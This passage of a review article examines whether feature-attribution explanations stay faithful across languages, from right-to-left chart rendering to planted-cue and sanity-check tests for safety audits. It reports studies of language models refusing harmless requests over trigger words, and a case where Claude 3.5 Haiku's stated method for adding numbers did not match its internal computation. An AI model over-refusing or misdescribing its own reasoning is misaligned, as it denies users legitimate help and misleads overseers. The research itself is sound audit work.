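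Karim and colleagues then calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each model, which sets their study apart from the others in the table. But they treat the highest sufficiency score as the best. Under DeYoung and colleagues' original formula, this means choosing the model whose rationale preserved the prediction worst. This interpretation would be correct only for a reversed formula, such as Zhao and Aletras's. They also report no random baseline, so a model could lead on comprehensiveness just because deleting any words lowers its confidence.

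The most basic problem is that Karim and colleagues' heat maps, by their own account, come from a Conv-LSTM, an older type of network, and not from their best model. The two models may give the same label because of different words, so a map that is entirely faithful to the Conv-LSTM can still mislead someone who wants to know why the better classifier flagged a post.

### When people cannot read the plot

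Even a faithful attribution is useless if readers can't read the words beside the scores. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* notes that SHAP doesn't support right-to-left text, so the researchers corrected the display by hand. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) measured this problem in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew.

SHAP and LIME compute the scores and pass them, with the words, to Matplotlib, a Python library that draws charts. Versions up to 3.10.8 draw right-to-left text badly in three ways. First, they put the letters in the wrong order. A computer stores a Hebrew word from its first letter to its last. The first letter belongs on the right, but Matplotlib draws it on the left, so the word appears backwards, as if an English chart showed "mlif" instead of "film".

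Second, Matplotlib doesn't join letters in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, where a letter usually connects to its neighbours and changes shape depending on its place in the word. Hebrew doesn't have this problem because its letters don't join. The problem is worst for Urdu because people usually write it in Nastaliq, a style in which connected letters follow a sloping line.

Third, the chart runs from left to right. A bar chart has its labels on the left, where a reader of Urdu looks last. A force plot, which shows how the words move the prediction from a starting value to its final value, also runs in the opposite direction to Urdu text.

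None of this changes the scores. When Zia and Malik call them "mathematically valid", they mean that the numbers are the same as before the plot was drawn. Unchanged numbers don't show that the scores are faithful to the model.

### Reading the labels back

To measure the damage, Zia and Malik trained a classifier for hate speech or offensive language in each of the four languages. For each language, they collected the five highest-scoring words or word pairs from each of up to 300 test posts, then sampled 200 words from these, balanced by word length. They drew each sampled word as a chart label and had Tesseract, a text-recognition program, read it back.

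The character error rate is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to recover the original text, divided by the original's length. If Tesseract reads "film" as "filn", the rate is 0.25, and if it reads the word backwards as "mlif", the rate is 1. A reversed word can score slightly lower when a letter stays in place. For example, "actor" becomes "rotca", with the "t" still in the middle, so the rate is 0.8.

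The table compares Matplotlib's default with a common workaround and with SHAP-RTL, Zia and Malik's own software. The last column gives Tesseract's error rate on correctly drawn words at a larger size.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions | Recognition reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
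| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

With the older version, Tesseract recovers almost nothing from the default labels. The workaround replaces each letter with a special character for its joined form and reverses the order before Matplotlib draws the word. This fixes Arabic, Persian and Hebrew but fails for Urdu. The Nastaliq font in the test can draw ordinary letters, which it joins by its own rules, but it lacks the special characters that the workaround puts in their place.

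Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, handles the order and joining of letters itself. Its default labels are about as accurate as those of SHAP-RTL in all four languages. But the new version breaks the workaround, because it reverses words that the workaround has already reversed. If a team used the workaround to fix its Arabic charts in 2025, a routine update could make them unreadable without producing an error message.

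The case for SHAP-RTL is therefore narrower than the comparison with the older version of Matplotlib suggests. SHAP-RTL works with both versions and chooses a suitable font for each language, whereas Matplotlib 3.11.0 draws Urdu in Nastaliq style only if the user supplies a Nataliq font. The test used the same suitable fonts throughout, so it doesn't measure the benefit of this font selection. SHAP-RTL also draws labels as images, which screen readers can't read and users can't search. For Arabic and Persian, updating Matplotlib and removing the workaround may be the better solution. Neither option changes the left-to-right layout.

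### What text recognition cannot measure

No human readers took part in the test. People may be able to work out a reversed Hebrew word that Tesseract misreads, so an error rate of 0.842 doesn't mean they would misread 84% of the letters. Tesseract's error rate is 0.374 even on correctly drawn Urdu, so the test can't detect small improvements there. Several methods score better than the reference, so it isn't a strict limit. Zia and Malik say only a study with native speakers could establish whether the corrected charts are easier to understand.

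They also used simple linear classifiers, which give each word and each pair of neighbouring words its own weight. This is a sensible choice for testing the display, because every score belongs to a readable word or pair. The task is harder with mBERT or XLM-R, which split words into pieces. SHAP-RTL needs whole words, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no correct form on its own. Someone must first combine the scores of the pieces, so even a correctly drawn Urdu chart could give a misleading ranking.

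The test also leaves out labels that mix scripts, although Urdu and Arabic posts often contain English words and hashtags. It doesn't cover right-to-left languages such as Pashto, Sindhi, Uyghur or Divehi.

SHAP-RTL can also send the post, its label and the top words with their scores to a generative model, which writes a short explanation in the reader's language. According to one Urdu example, *kafir* ("infidel") presents people as religious enemies, and the surrounding call to violence strengthens the case for the label. The study's linear classifiers only add up fixed weights for words and word pairs, so this explanation would wrongly suggest that they understand context. However, the example's label, "Religious", isn't one of the three that the study's Urdu classifier uses, so it is unclear which model the text is meant to explain. Zia and Malik haven't tested whether these explanations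 are faithful, and they warn that fluent text may seem authoritative even when the scores behind it are wrong.

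## What the failures imply for safety analysis

Some analysts use attribution scores to judge whether a system is safe or fair, for example to find out why a moderation classifier flags certain posts or why a chatbot refuses harmless requests. If the scores are unfaithful in the language of the input, an analyst may approve a biased classifier, retrain a model on the wrong examples or reject a justified appeal.

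### Four uses and the inferences behind them

One use of feature attribution is to audit classifiers that detect harmful content. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a RoBERTa classifier with high overall accuracy. SHAP scores were concentrated on explicit words, and the study concludes that the classifier relies too heavily on them and has trouble with indirect toxicity. Integrated gradients spread attribution over more tokens, which the study associates with the use of context.

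An auditor may take SHAP scores concentrated on one token as a sign that a classifier reacts to single words. This check can miss the same behavior when the tokenizer splits words into more pieces, because SHAP divides a word's credit among them. If an insult is one token in English and four in Amharic, a classifier that reacts only to the complete insult in both languages could look as if it uses more of the sentence in the Amharic heat map. The auditor might then approve it for Amharic but reject it for English.

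Attributions can also expose spurious cues, which are words that influence a model's output more than they should. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) used gradient-based attribution to study why Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmless instructions. One example was a request for the recipe of a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour at a party. The model gave such words too much weight and largely ignored the rest of the instruction. The study then extracted the three highest-scoring tokens from each instruction in two datasets and found words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" at the top.

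An analyst may infer from a list like this that the listed words matter and the missing ones don't. The second inference is weaker in languages with high fertility. If the tokenizer splits one trigger word into three pieces, those pieces can fill all three places and push a second trigger off the list. The analyst would then find fewer triggers per instruction in that language, even if the model reacts to the same words as in English.

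*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) used attributions to rank the 20 tokens most involved in false refusals for several models. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high in different model families, and the study suggests that these may be universal triggers. Qwen and Gemma models also reacted frequently to "sneak" and "ians". The second looks like the end of a word such as "Asians" or "Christians", so even in English the list does not show which group's name contributed to the refusal.

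The study suggests that models from the same family react to similar tokens because they inherited artifacts of their safety training. But such models usually share a tokenizer too, so their scores may share any errors it causes. In a language with many word endings, a ranking of tokens could miss a trigger. A verb meaning "steal" may occur in dozens of forms that the tokenizer splits in different places, and no single piece may be common enough to reach the top 20. The analyst would then wrongly infer that the model has no such trigger in that language.

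*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used SHAP, removal or masking of individual tokens, and integrated gradients to look for tokens that induce refusals. Agreement between the methods makes some errors less likely, but all three score tokens, so splitting words into tokens can cause the same errors in all of them. A developer who trusts a wrong result might add training examples with harmless uses of the highlighted word, but the model would still refuse because of a different word.

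The fourth use is human review. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests explanations may help moderators who check a classifier's decisions. A moderator who sees highlighted words infers that the classifier flagged the post because of them. If the highlights fall on a rude word but the classifier reacted to the name of an ethnic group, the decision looks ordinary and the moderator has no reason to report bias. If they fall on "the" and "of", the moderator may think the classifier made a mistake and restore a post that is abusive.

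Basu and Chakraborty warn that explanations that do worse than random words actively mislead users. This is an inference, because their experiments measured models, not readers. Some readers would probably ignore an explanation that highlights the word "a". They are more likely to believe one that is plausible but unfaithful, and a moderator who doesn't know the language well can hardly tell that it is unfaithful. Zia and Malik showed that software may also display Urdu, Arabic, Persian or Hebrew words so badly that even native speakers struggle to read them.

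### When the measuring tool differs between languages

Fairness audits check whether a moderation system treats groups differently. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that examined model outputs directly, testing how readily models produce toxic text about 1,266 identity groups. An auditor who uses attributions to compare languages has a further source of error, because the attributions themselves may be unreliable.

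A classifier has flagged 100 posts in each of two languages, wrongly relying on a group name in 30 posts per language. An auditor who doesn't know this counts the posts in which the attributions highlight the group name.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in which the classifier relied on the group name | 30 | 30 |
| Share of these that the attributions reveal | 90% | 60% |
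| Cases the auditor finds | 27 | 18 |

The attributions missed 3 cases in the first language and 12 in the second, so the auditor concludes that the classifier treats the second language more fairly, although it treats both the same. From the attributions alone, an auditor can't tell whether a difference between languages comes from the attribution method or from the classifier.

A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in a false conclusion, because it would reduce random error but not change the difference between 90% and 60%. With 100 posts per language, a gap between 27 and 18 cases could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). With 1,000 posts per language and the same rates, the auditor would find 270 and 180 cases, and chance would no longer be a credible explanation.

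Equal counts can be misleading too, because they can hide a real difference in treatment. If the classifier relied on the group name in 20 posts in the first language and 30 in the second, the auditor would find 18 in both.

An auditor who knows how often the method errs can correct the counts. Let $p$ be the true share of flagged posts in which the classifier relied on the group name, $s$ the share of these that the attributions reveal, and $f$ the share of the remaining posts in which the attributions highlight the name wrongly. The share of posts that the auditor counts is then, on average,

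$$q = ps + (1-p)f \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $f$ was zero, so $18/0.6$ gives the correct 30 cases. If the method also wrongly highlights the name in 10% of the other 70 posts in the second language, the auditor counts 25 cases. Dividing 25 by 0.6 gives about 42, while the full formula gives $(0.25-0.1)/(0.6-0.1) = 0.3$, or 30 cases.

It is hard to find $s$ and $f$ for a real classifier because nobody knows which words it used. One way to estimate them is to plant a known cue in a model, but the estimate will be imprecise if the test is small. For example, if $f$ is zero and the method finds a planted cue in 30 of 50 posts, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ is roughly 46% to 74%. The 18 cases in the audit could then mean that the true number is anywhere from about 24 to 39.

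The rates may also change with the type of text. Basu and Chakraborty found that attributions for GPT-2 beat random tokens in 52.4% of comparisons on an original German dataset, but in only 34.1% on their control, which used English film-review sentences machine-translated into German. This suggests that an error rate from German film reviews may not apply to German product complaints, although a win rate doesn't measure the share of cues that a method reveals. The auditor should estimate the error rate on the kind of posts in the audit.

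Other safety measurements have the same weakness. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that models often write erratic text in languages for which they had no task-specific training, and that these grammatical failures can confound a safety evaluation. An evaluator may count a garbled answer as safe because it contains nothing harmful, or as unsafe because it contains no clear refusal. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, cite work showing that language models that grade other models' answers often agree poorly with people, particularly in low-resource languages. An auditor who uses both unreliable attributions and an unreliable automatic grader can't assume that their errors cancel out.

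### How much safety research covers other languages

To estimate error rates in a language, an auditor needs suitable texts and earlier results, but safety research provides few of either for most languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between research on English and research on other languages. Researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, and about half of the papers that used only English didn't name the language. Readers of those papers may mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

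The review covers conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it leaves out work published only elsewhere, such as company reports. It also predates the most recent work. But its warning that averages over many languages hide poor results in the worst ones applies directly to attribution. A method that reveals a cue 90% of the time in nine languages and 60% in a tenth averages 87%, which would reassure most readers.

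Newer reviews show that researchers now include more languages, though often with little depth. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They divided the tests into 15 categories, such as translation, coding and safety. The ten languages with the most resources had tests in a median of 14 categories, while the 160 with the fewest typically had them in one to three. In the lowest resource class, translation made up 29% of the entries and safety about 1%. They counted only about 25 dataset-language combinations for safety or toxicity, almost all in higher-resource languages, and described safety coverage of low-resource languages as "effectively nonexistent".

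The figure of 25 can't be a count of all existing safety tests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists many datasets that specialise in safety, and just two of them, XSafety with 10 languages and PolygloToxicityPrompts with 17, provide 27 combinations of dataset and language. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks, so their count reflects how rarely general evaluations include safety, not how few safety datasets exist. Their conclusion about low-resource languages still seems broadly right, because Lemofouet and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 papers down to 50 and also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions.

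A dataset may also cover a language less well than its description suggests. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, one language at a time. It warns that a collection with 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a given language, checked by one person. Some datasets also reuse the same original texts with new labels, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

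They found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili, so anyone checking attributions for a self-harm classifier in Hausa would have to translate examples or collect new ones. When one project processed both languages in the same way, its Swahili translations passed the project's quality threshold, but its Hausa translations of policy texts did not. An attribution test on these texts could therefore give worse results in Hausa because of the translations, even if the attribution method worked equally well in both languages.

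*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) both report that safeguards can also be weaker in low-resource languages. This makes reliable audits more valuable in the languages where auditors know least about their tools. Lemofouet and colleagues organise the field into alignment methods, risks, benchmarks and the transfer of safety training between languages, but do not include the reliability of explanations as a theme.

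### Reasons to think that little is at stake

One can object that safety decisions rarely depend on attribution scores, because an auditor can test for a suspected cue directly. In the invented example, replacing the group name in each flagged post would reveal about 30 cases in both languages, provided the replacements are natural and leave the rest of the post intact. Attributions are useful mainly for suggesting cues nobody has thought of, which an analyst can then test.

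This argument works well for false alarms. If an attribution wrongly highlights a word, replacing that word in the follow-up test will change nothing, and the analyst loses only some time. The argument doesn't work for cues that the attributions miss, because the analyst has nothing to follow up. A speaker of the language might think of the missing cue, but audits of low-resource languages often lack such speakers.

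Access to models is another reason for doubt. Integrated gradients and other gradient-based methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't compute them for a commercial model they can only query. Removing words or estimating Shapley values requires only outputs, but the scores are much cruder if the company provides the final answer without its probability. If developers with full access rely on direct tests of behaviour and other tools, unfaithful attributions in Hausa would hardly affect their decisions about the largest models.

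The objection is weaker for moderation. Researchers who build classifiers for Bengali, Urdu or Amharic often start from models with public weights, such as mBERT and XLM-R, and they do publish attributions to explain individual decisions. The refusal studies above also examined models with public weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Unfaithful attributions are therefore most likely to matter in small, locally built systems, where few people would check them.

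Outsiders can also test some explanations of commercial models without access to the weights, but the result can depend on the test. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the reasoning that ten advanced models had written for six tasks. They judged faithfulness both by a raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency score and by how often the tested steps beat randomly chosen ones. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score indicated a faithful explanation. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost any steps damaged the answer, but the tested steps beat random ones in only 19% of comparisons.

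Asking the model for its reasons is even easier, but its explanation may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It gave the right answer and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as people are taught to do. But the researchers found that the model had used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to determine its last digit.

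### Tracing what happens inside the model

In feature attribution, a feature is a part of the input. Lindsey and colleagues use a different approach, in which a feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "harmful request". These internal features may avoid some of the problems that tokens cause in different languages.

The method begins with a replacement model, which imitates part of the original network but uses 30 million features in place of neurons, which are harder to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers compute how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. They remove the features that contribute little and group the rest by meaning. The result, an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about the steps between input and output. To test it, they suppress or activate features in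 the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Tracing a model's internal features can reveal a step that a heat map cannot show. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, although it would write one for either substance alone. Word scores could show that both names matter, but tracing can connect the two chemicals to internal features for danger, then to features for harmful requests, and finally to the refusal.

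In the multilingual experiments, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation was shared across the languages, and 20 of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to make the new features six times as strong as normal, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

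In the French example, the tokenizer splits *contraire* ("opposite") into several tokens, but the model combines them and activates abstract features that it also uses for other languages. An analyst who examines these features doesn't have to decide whether to add or average the tokens' scores. This works only if the model recognises the word, which is less certain for a rare Swahili verb form than for a common French noun.

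Active features don't always have the same influence. Only 10 of the 27 were important enough to remain in the simplified graphs for all three languages. Tests that compare attributions across translations assume that a model reasons similarly when it gives equivalent answers. Even for a very simple question, the internal evidence only partly supports that assumption.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared whole paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, measuring overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. English was still the default output language, since the shared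 features had stronger direct connections to English words.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) extended the approach to models the researchers could examine themselves, to find out why they perform better in the dominant training language. It likewise found that languages share representations, which language-specific processing then turns into words. If this pattern is general, a model could understand a request in a low-resource language and still express its answer badly. An input attribution would explain the output without showing which stage caused the problem.

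Shared features for "opposite" don't show that languages share the features behind refusals. According to Lindsey and colleagues, models seem to learn about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, then connect them to general "harmful request" features during later training. If the later training is mostly in English, the connections may be weaker for requests in Hausa, but this is conjecture, and the experiments with opposites can't test it.

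Lemofouet and colleagues describe Soteria, a related method that combines internal attribution with an intervention. It uses gradients to identify the attention heads (small components of attention layers) that contribute to harmful outputs in a particular language, then adjusts only those heads. Harmful outputs fall sharply, which is evidence that the heads matter, although other parts of the model may matter too.

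Internal tracing is not yet a reliable replacement for input attribution. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successful cases. Their graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model combined information from certain words. This limited even the experiment with opposites, where an important step depended on attention. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most outsiders don't have.

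They warn that the method would very likely miss some computations that are important for safety. If it finds nothing wrong, this should lower one's estimate of the danger only modestly. The success rate may also depend on the language. The replacement model could imitate the original less accurately on text that was rare in its training data, and researchers who don't know a language may mislabel the features involved in processing it. If the method then finds fewer problems in that language, an auditor could again wrongly conclude that the model is fairer in it. Researchers could check for part of this problem by comparing how much of the original model's activity the replacement model fails to reproduce in each language.

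## Checks to run before relying on an attribution in a new language

An auditor can measure how often an attribution method misses a cue in Swahili by training a copy of the model to rely on a chosen word, then checking whether the attribution points to that word. The chosen word provides a known right answer, which natural texts lack because nobody knows which words the model used.

### Planting a cue

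Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed this test for English classifiers. It has five steps:

1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, the invented token "#0" makes the label negative and "#1" makes it positive.
2. Copy some training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 20% in this way.
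3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain a cue. The model trained on mixed data should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the model trained on mixed data and check whether the cue ranks first.

The fourth step establishes the right answer without asking people which words the model should have used. In the experiment, BERT classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on every such test, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Planting the cue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

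Two harder rules use a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" counts only if another special token is also in the text. In the other, the order of the two tokens decides the label. The table gives the share of cue tokens that rank at the top in BERT attributions, averaged over two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. If only one of a rule's two tokens is in the top two, the share is 50%.

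| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $L_2$ norm | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Gradient, mean | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| Input times gradient | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 99% | 75% | 75% |

The gradient norm finds nearly every cue, while the mean of the same gradient finds fewer than half. But the norm has no sign, so it can't show which label a cue supports. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In an LSTM, input times gradient found all the single-token cues, while the gradient norm found 77% of them.

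LIME can miss cues when it uses too few samples. On toxic comments, raising the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 improved its detection of single-token cues in BERT from 67% to 98%. This strengthens the suspicion that sampling noise lowered LIME's score in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, which used only 50 samples.

These results are from older models, and Bastings and colleagues trained each one only once. There seems to be no published planted-cue test in a language other than English. *GECOBench* (2024) gets known answers by controlling gendered words instead, but that design would be hard to transfer to Swahili, where the pronoun *yeye* means both "he" and "she".

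### Comparing English with Swahili

Suppose an auditor plants cues in a multilingual classifier and tests 200 inputs per language. The cue ranks first in 180 English inputs (90%) and 150 Swahili ones (75%). The gap is 15 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}}$$

or about 8 to 22 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the 200 results are independent of each other.

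The inputs may not be independent, because inputs with the same cue tend to give similar results. Suppose the auditor used 10 cues per language with 20 inputs each, and results for the same cue have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, and the interval widens to about −1 to 31 points. Using more cues with fewer inputs each would help more than adding inputs for the same cues. The interval also doesn't account for differences between training runs, so the auditor should train several copies of the model.

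The model needs to have learned the rule equally well in both languages. If it follows the cue in 99% of English texts but only 85% of Swahili ones, some of the gap comes from the model, and the attributions may correctly show that it used other words. The auditor should therefore repeat the fourth step in each language.

### Choosing the cues

Bastings and colleagues added their invented tokens to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer never split them. This is sensible for comparing methods in English, but in a comparison of languages it leaves out word splitting, one of the main suspected causes of unreliable scores. The auditor should instead use words that the tokenizer splits the way it splits ordinary words in each language.

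To find such words, the auditor can run the tokenizer on a few thousand sentences and count how many pieces it splits each content word into. If it keeps 25% of Swahili content words whole and splits most of the others into three pieces, the cues should split in about the same proportions. Existing words can serve as cues if the auditor removes training texts in which they occur with the wrong label. The cues should also be about equally common in both languages, since rarity could affect the scores separately from splitting.

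The auditor can then compare cues with the same number of pieces. The invented results might break down like this:

| Cue | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 152 of 160 (95%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Three tokens | 28 of 40 (70%) | 102 of 150 (68%) |
| All | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Here, the method does about equally well in both languages on cues with the same number of pieces. Swahili scores lower overall because more of its cues are split into three pieces, so scoring whole words might close the gap. If Swahili were also 15 points behind on single-token cues, splitting could not explain that gap, and the auditor would have to examine the model or the rest of the sentence.

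The auditor should also vary the cue's position. In five chat models, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that the first token of the prompt had the highest attribution in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model. In a model where this happens often, a cue at the start could rank first because of its position. Text length also matters, because most methods in the English experiment did worse on longer inputs. A Swahili sentence may have fewer words than its translation but more tokens, so the auditor should report both counts.

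Rules with two tokens can also reveal false alarms. Bastings and colleagues inserted one token of the pair into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model can learn to ignore that token when it appears without the other. If the attribution ranks the token first even though removing it leaves the output unchanged, the attribution is wrong. Counting these errors gives the false-alarm rate, which an auditor needs along with the detection rate to correct a comparison between languages.

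### What a planted cue cannot show

A method that finds planted cues may still miss natural ones. A planted cue decides the label completely, while the name of an ethnic group might raise the probability of "toxic" by ten percentage points, and only next to certain other words. A method that finds simple planted cues may also miss more complex ones. In the LSTM, input times gradient found 100% of single-token cues in long film reviews but only 35% of the tokens when the cue depended on context. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that tests with known answers give only partial validation, because they can't cover every real situation.

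Failing this check is more informative than passing it. If a method often misses a word that decides the label on its own, there is little reason to trust it with weaker cues in the same language.

Checking only whether the cue ranks first also ignores the size of the scores. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, illustrate this with two-input models of tabular data. One model has weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and a second has weights of 0.99 and 0.98. The inputs rank in the same order in both, so comparing rankings can't tell the models apart, although the second input matters far more in the second model.

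Finally, the test examines a retrained copy, not the model in use. Someone who can only query a commercial model can't run it.

### Scrambling the model

The randomised-weights test needs no retraining. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This erases what the model learned, so its explanations should change greatly. If an explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned.

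In experiments on images, plain gradients changed when layers of the network had random weights, but guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes through the network, stayed almost the same. Heat maps from input times gradient and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those from the original network.

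A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let $F = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with inputs of 10 and 1 and weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Input times gradient gives scores of 2 and 0.5. If random weights of −0.4 and 0.3 replace the learned ones, the scores become −4 and 0.3. The first score changes sign but is still larger in magnitude, because the first input is larger. The plain gradient is just the weights, so its largest score in magnitude moves from the second input to the first.

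Text gives different results. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled the weights of a BERT classifier of English film reviews. The similarity between the integrated gradients before and after scrambling fell to about zero, whether or not the method multiplied by the input. They suggest that positive and negative scores cancel when summed over the embedding dimensions. Scores don't cancel under the $L_2$ norm, so this result doesn't show that norm-based scores would pass the check.

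The test would show the flaw in the embedding-only method that did well in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of translations, because scrambling every layer above the embeddings would leave its scores unchanged. It could also reveal a bias from splitting words. If software adds up non-negative scores for a word's pieces, a three-piece word will tend to rank high even in a scrambled model. If scores before and after scrambling correlate in Swahili but not in English, the number of pieces per word is a likely reason, and the auditor can repeat the test with averages instead of sums.

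A related test is to train a model on shuffled labels, which it has to memorise. If its explanations are the same as those from a model trained on the correct labels, they don't depend on the relationship between texts and labels.

Both tests can only reject a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be uninformative. Random scores would pass because they change every time. Failures also need careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when images contain several objects but only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model.

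### Which faithfulness scores to trust

Natural texts still require a faithfulness metric, and metrics can be wrong too. One can test a metric on pairs of explanations, $u$ and $v$, of which $u$ is more faithful. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives $u$ the higher score:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}[F(u) > F(v)]$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

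In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used real attributions as $u$ and random scores as $v$. For BERT on three English datasets, comprehensiveness scored the real attribution as more faithful in 76.7% of pairs, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. A metric that checks whether removing the top token changes the label did so in only 8.1%, mostly because the label rarely changed for either explanation and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

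This assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which Basu and Chakraborty found to be false for many combinations of model and dataset. When it is false, a metric would be marked down for correctly scoring a bad attribution poorly. The results also vary between studies. Comprehensiveness, for example, did much worse in Zhao and Aletras's similar English test.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this assumption by changing which facts a model treats as true, mostly by putting false facts in the prompt. Suppose one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first version, so a good metric should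 score it higher for that version than "Because London is the capital."

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for explanations in words, not for attribution scores, with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks. No metric was significantly above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight, but significantly so in only five. The metric closest to feature attribution uses SHAP to compare the input tokens behind an answer with those behind its explanation. For written reasoning about analogies, it scored 0.94 with Gemma but only 0.32 with Qwen. That task is weak evidence, however, because their own check suggests that the models often did not adopt the false facts.

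Metrics based on changes in confidence did better than those based on whether the answer changed. For one metric on fact-checking, using confidence raised the score from 0.008 to 0.824. Ties probably explain much of this, since a metric that always ties scores 0 rather than 0.50. The advantage still matters in practice, because an analyst can't identify the better explanation with a metric that usually ties. Chan and colleagues' results for attributions support the same conclusion.

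Neither study covers Swahili, but an auditor can use planted cues to test the metric. For each text, a correct ranking puts the cue first and an incorrect one puts it last. If comprehensiveness scores the correct ranking higher in 95% of English texts but only 70% of Swahili ones, its Swahili results are less trustworthy. Even a good result would apply only to strong cues. Rawal and colleagues add that metrics based on changing the input may favour methods that also change the input. For example, a method that removes one word at a time has an advantage in a test that removes words.

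### Interventions, whole words and native readers

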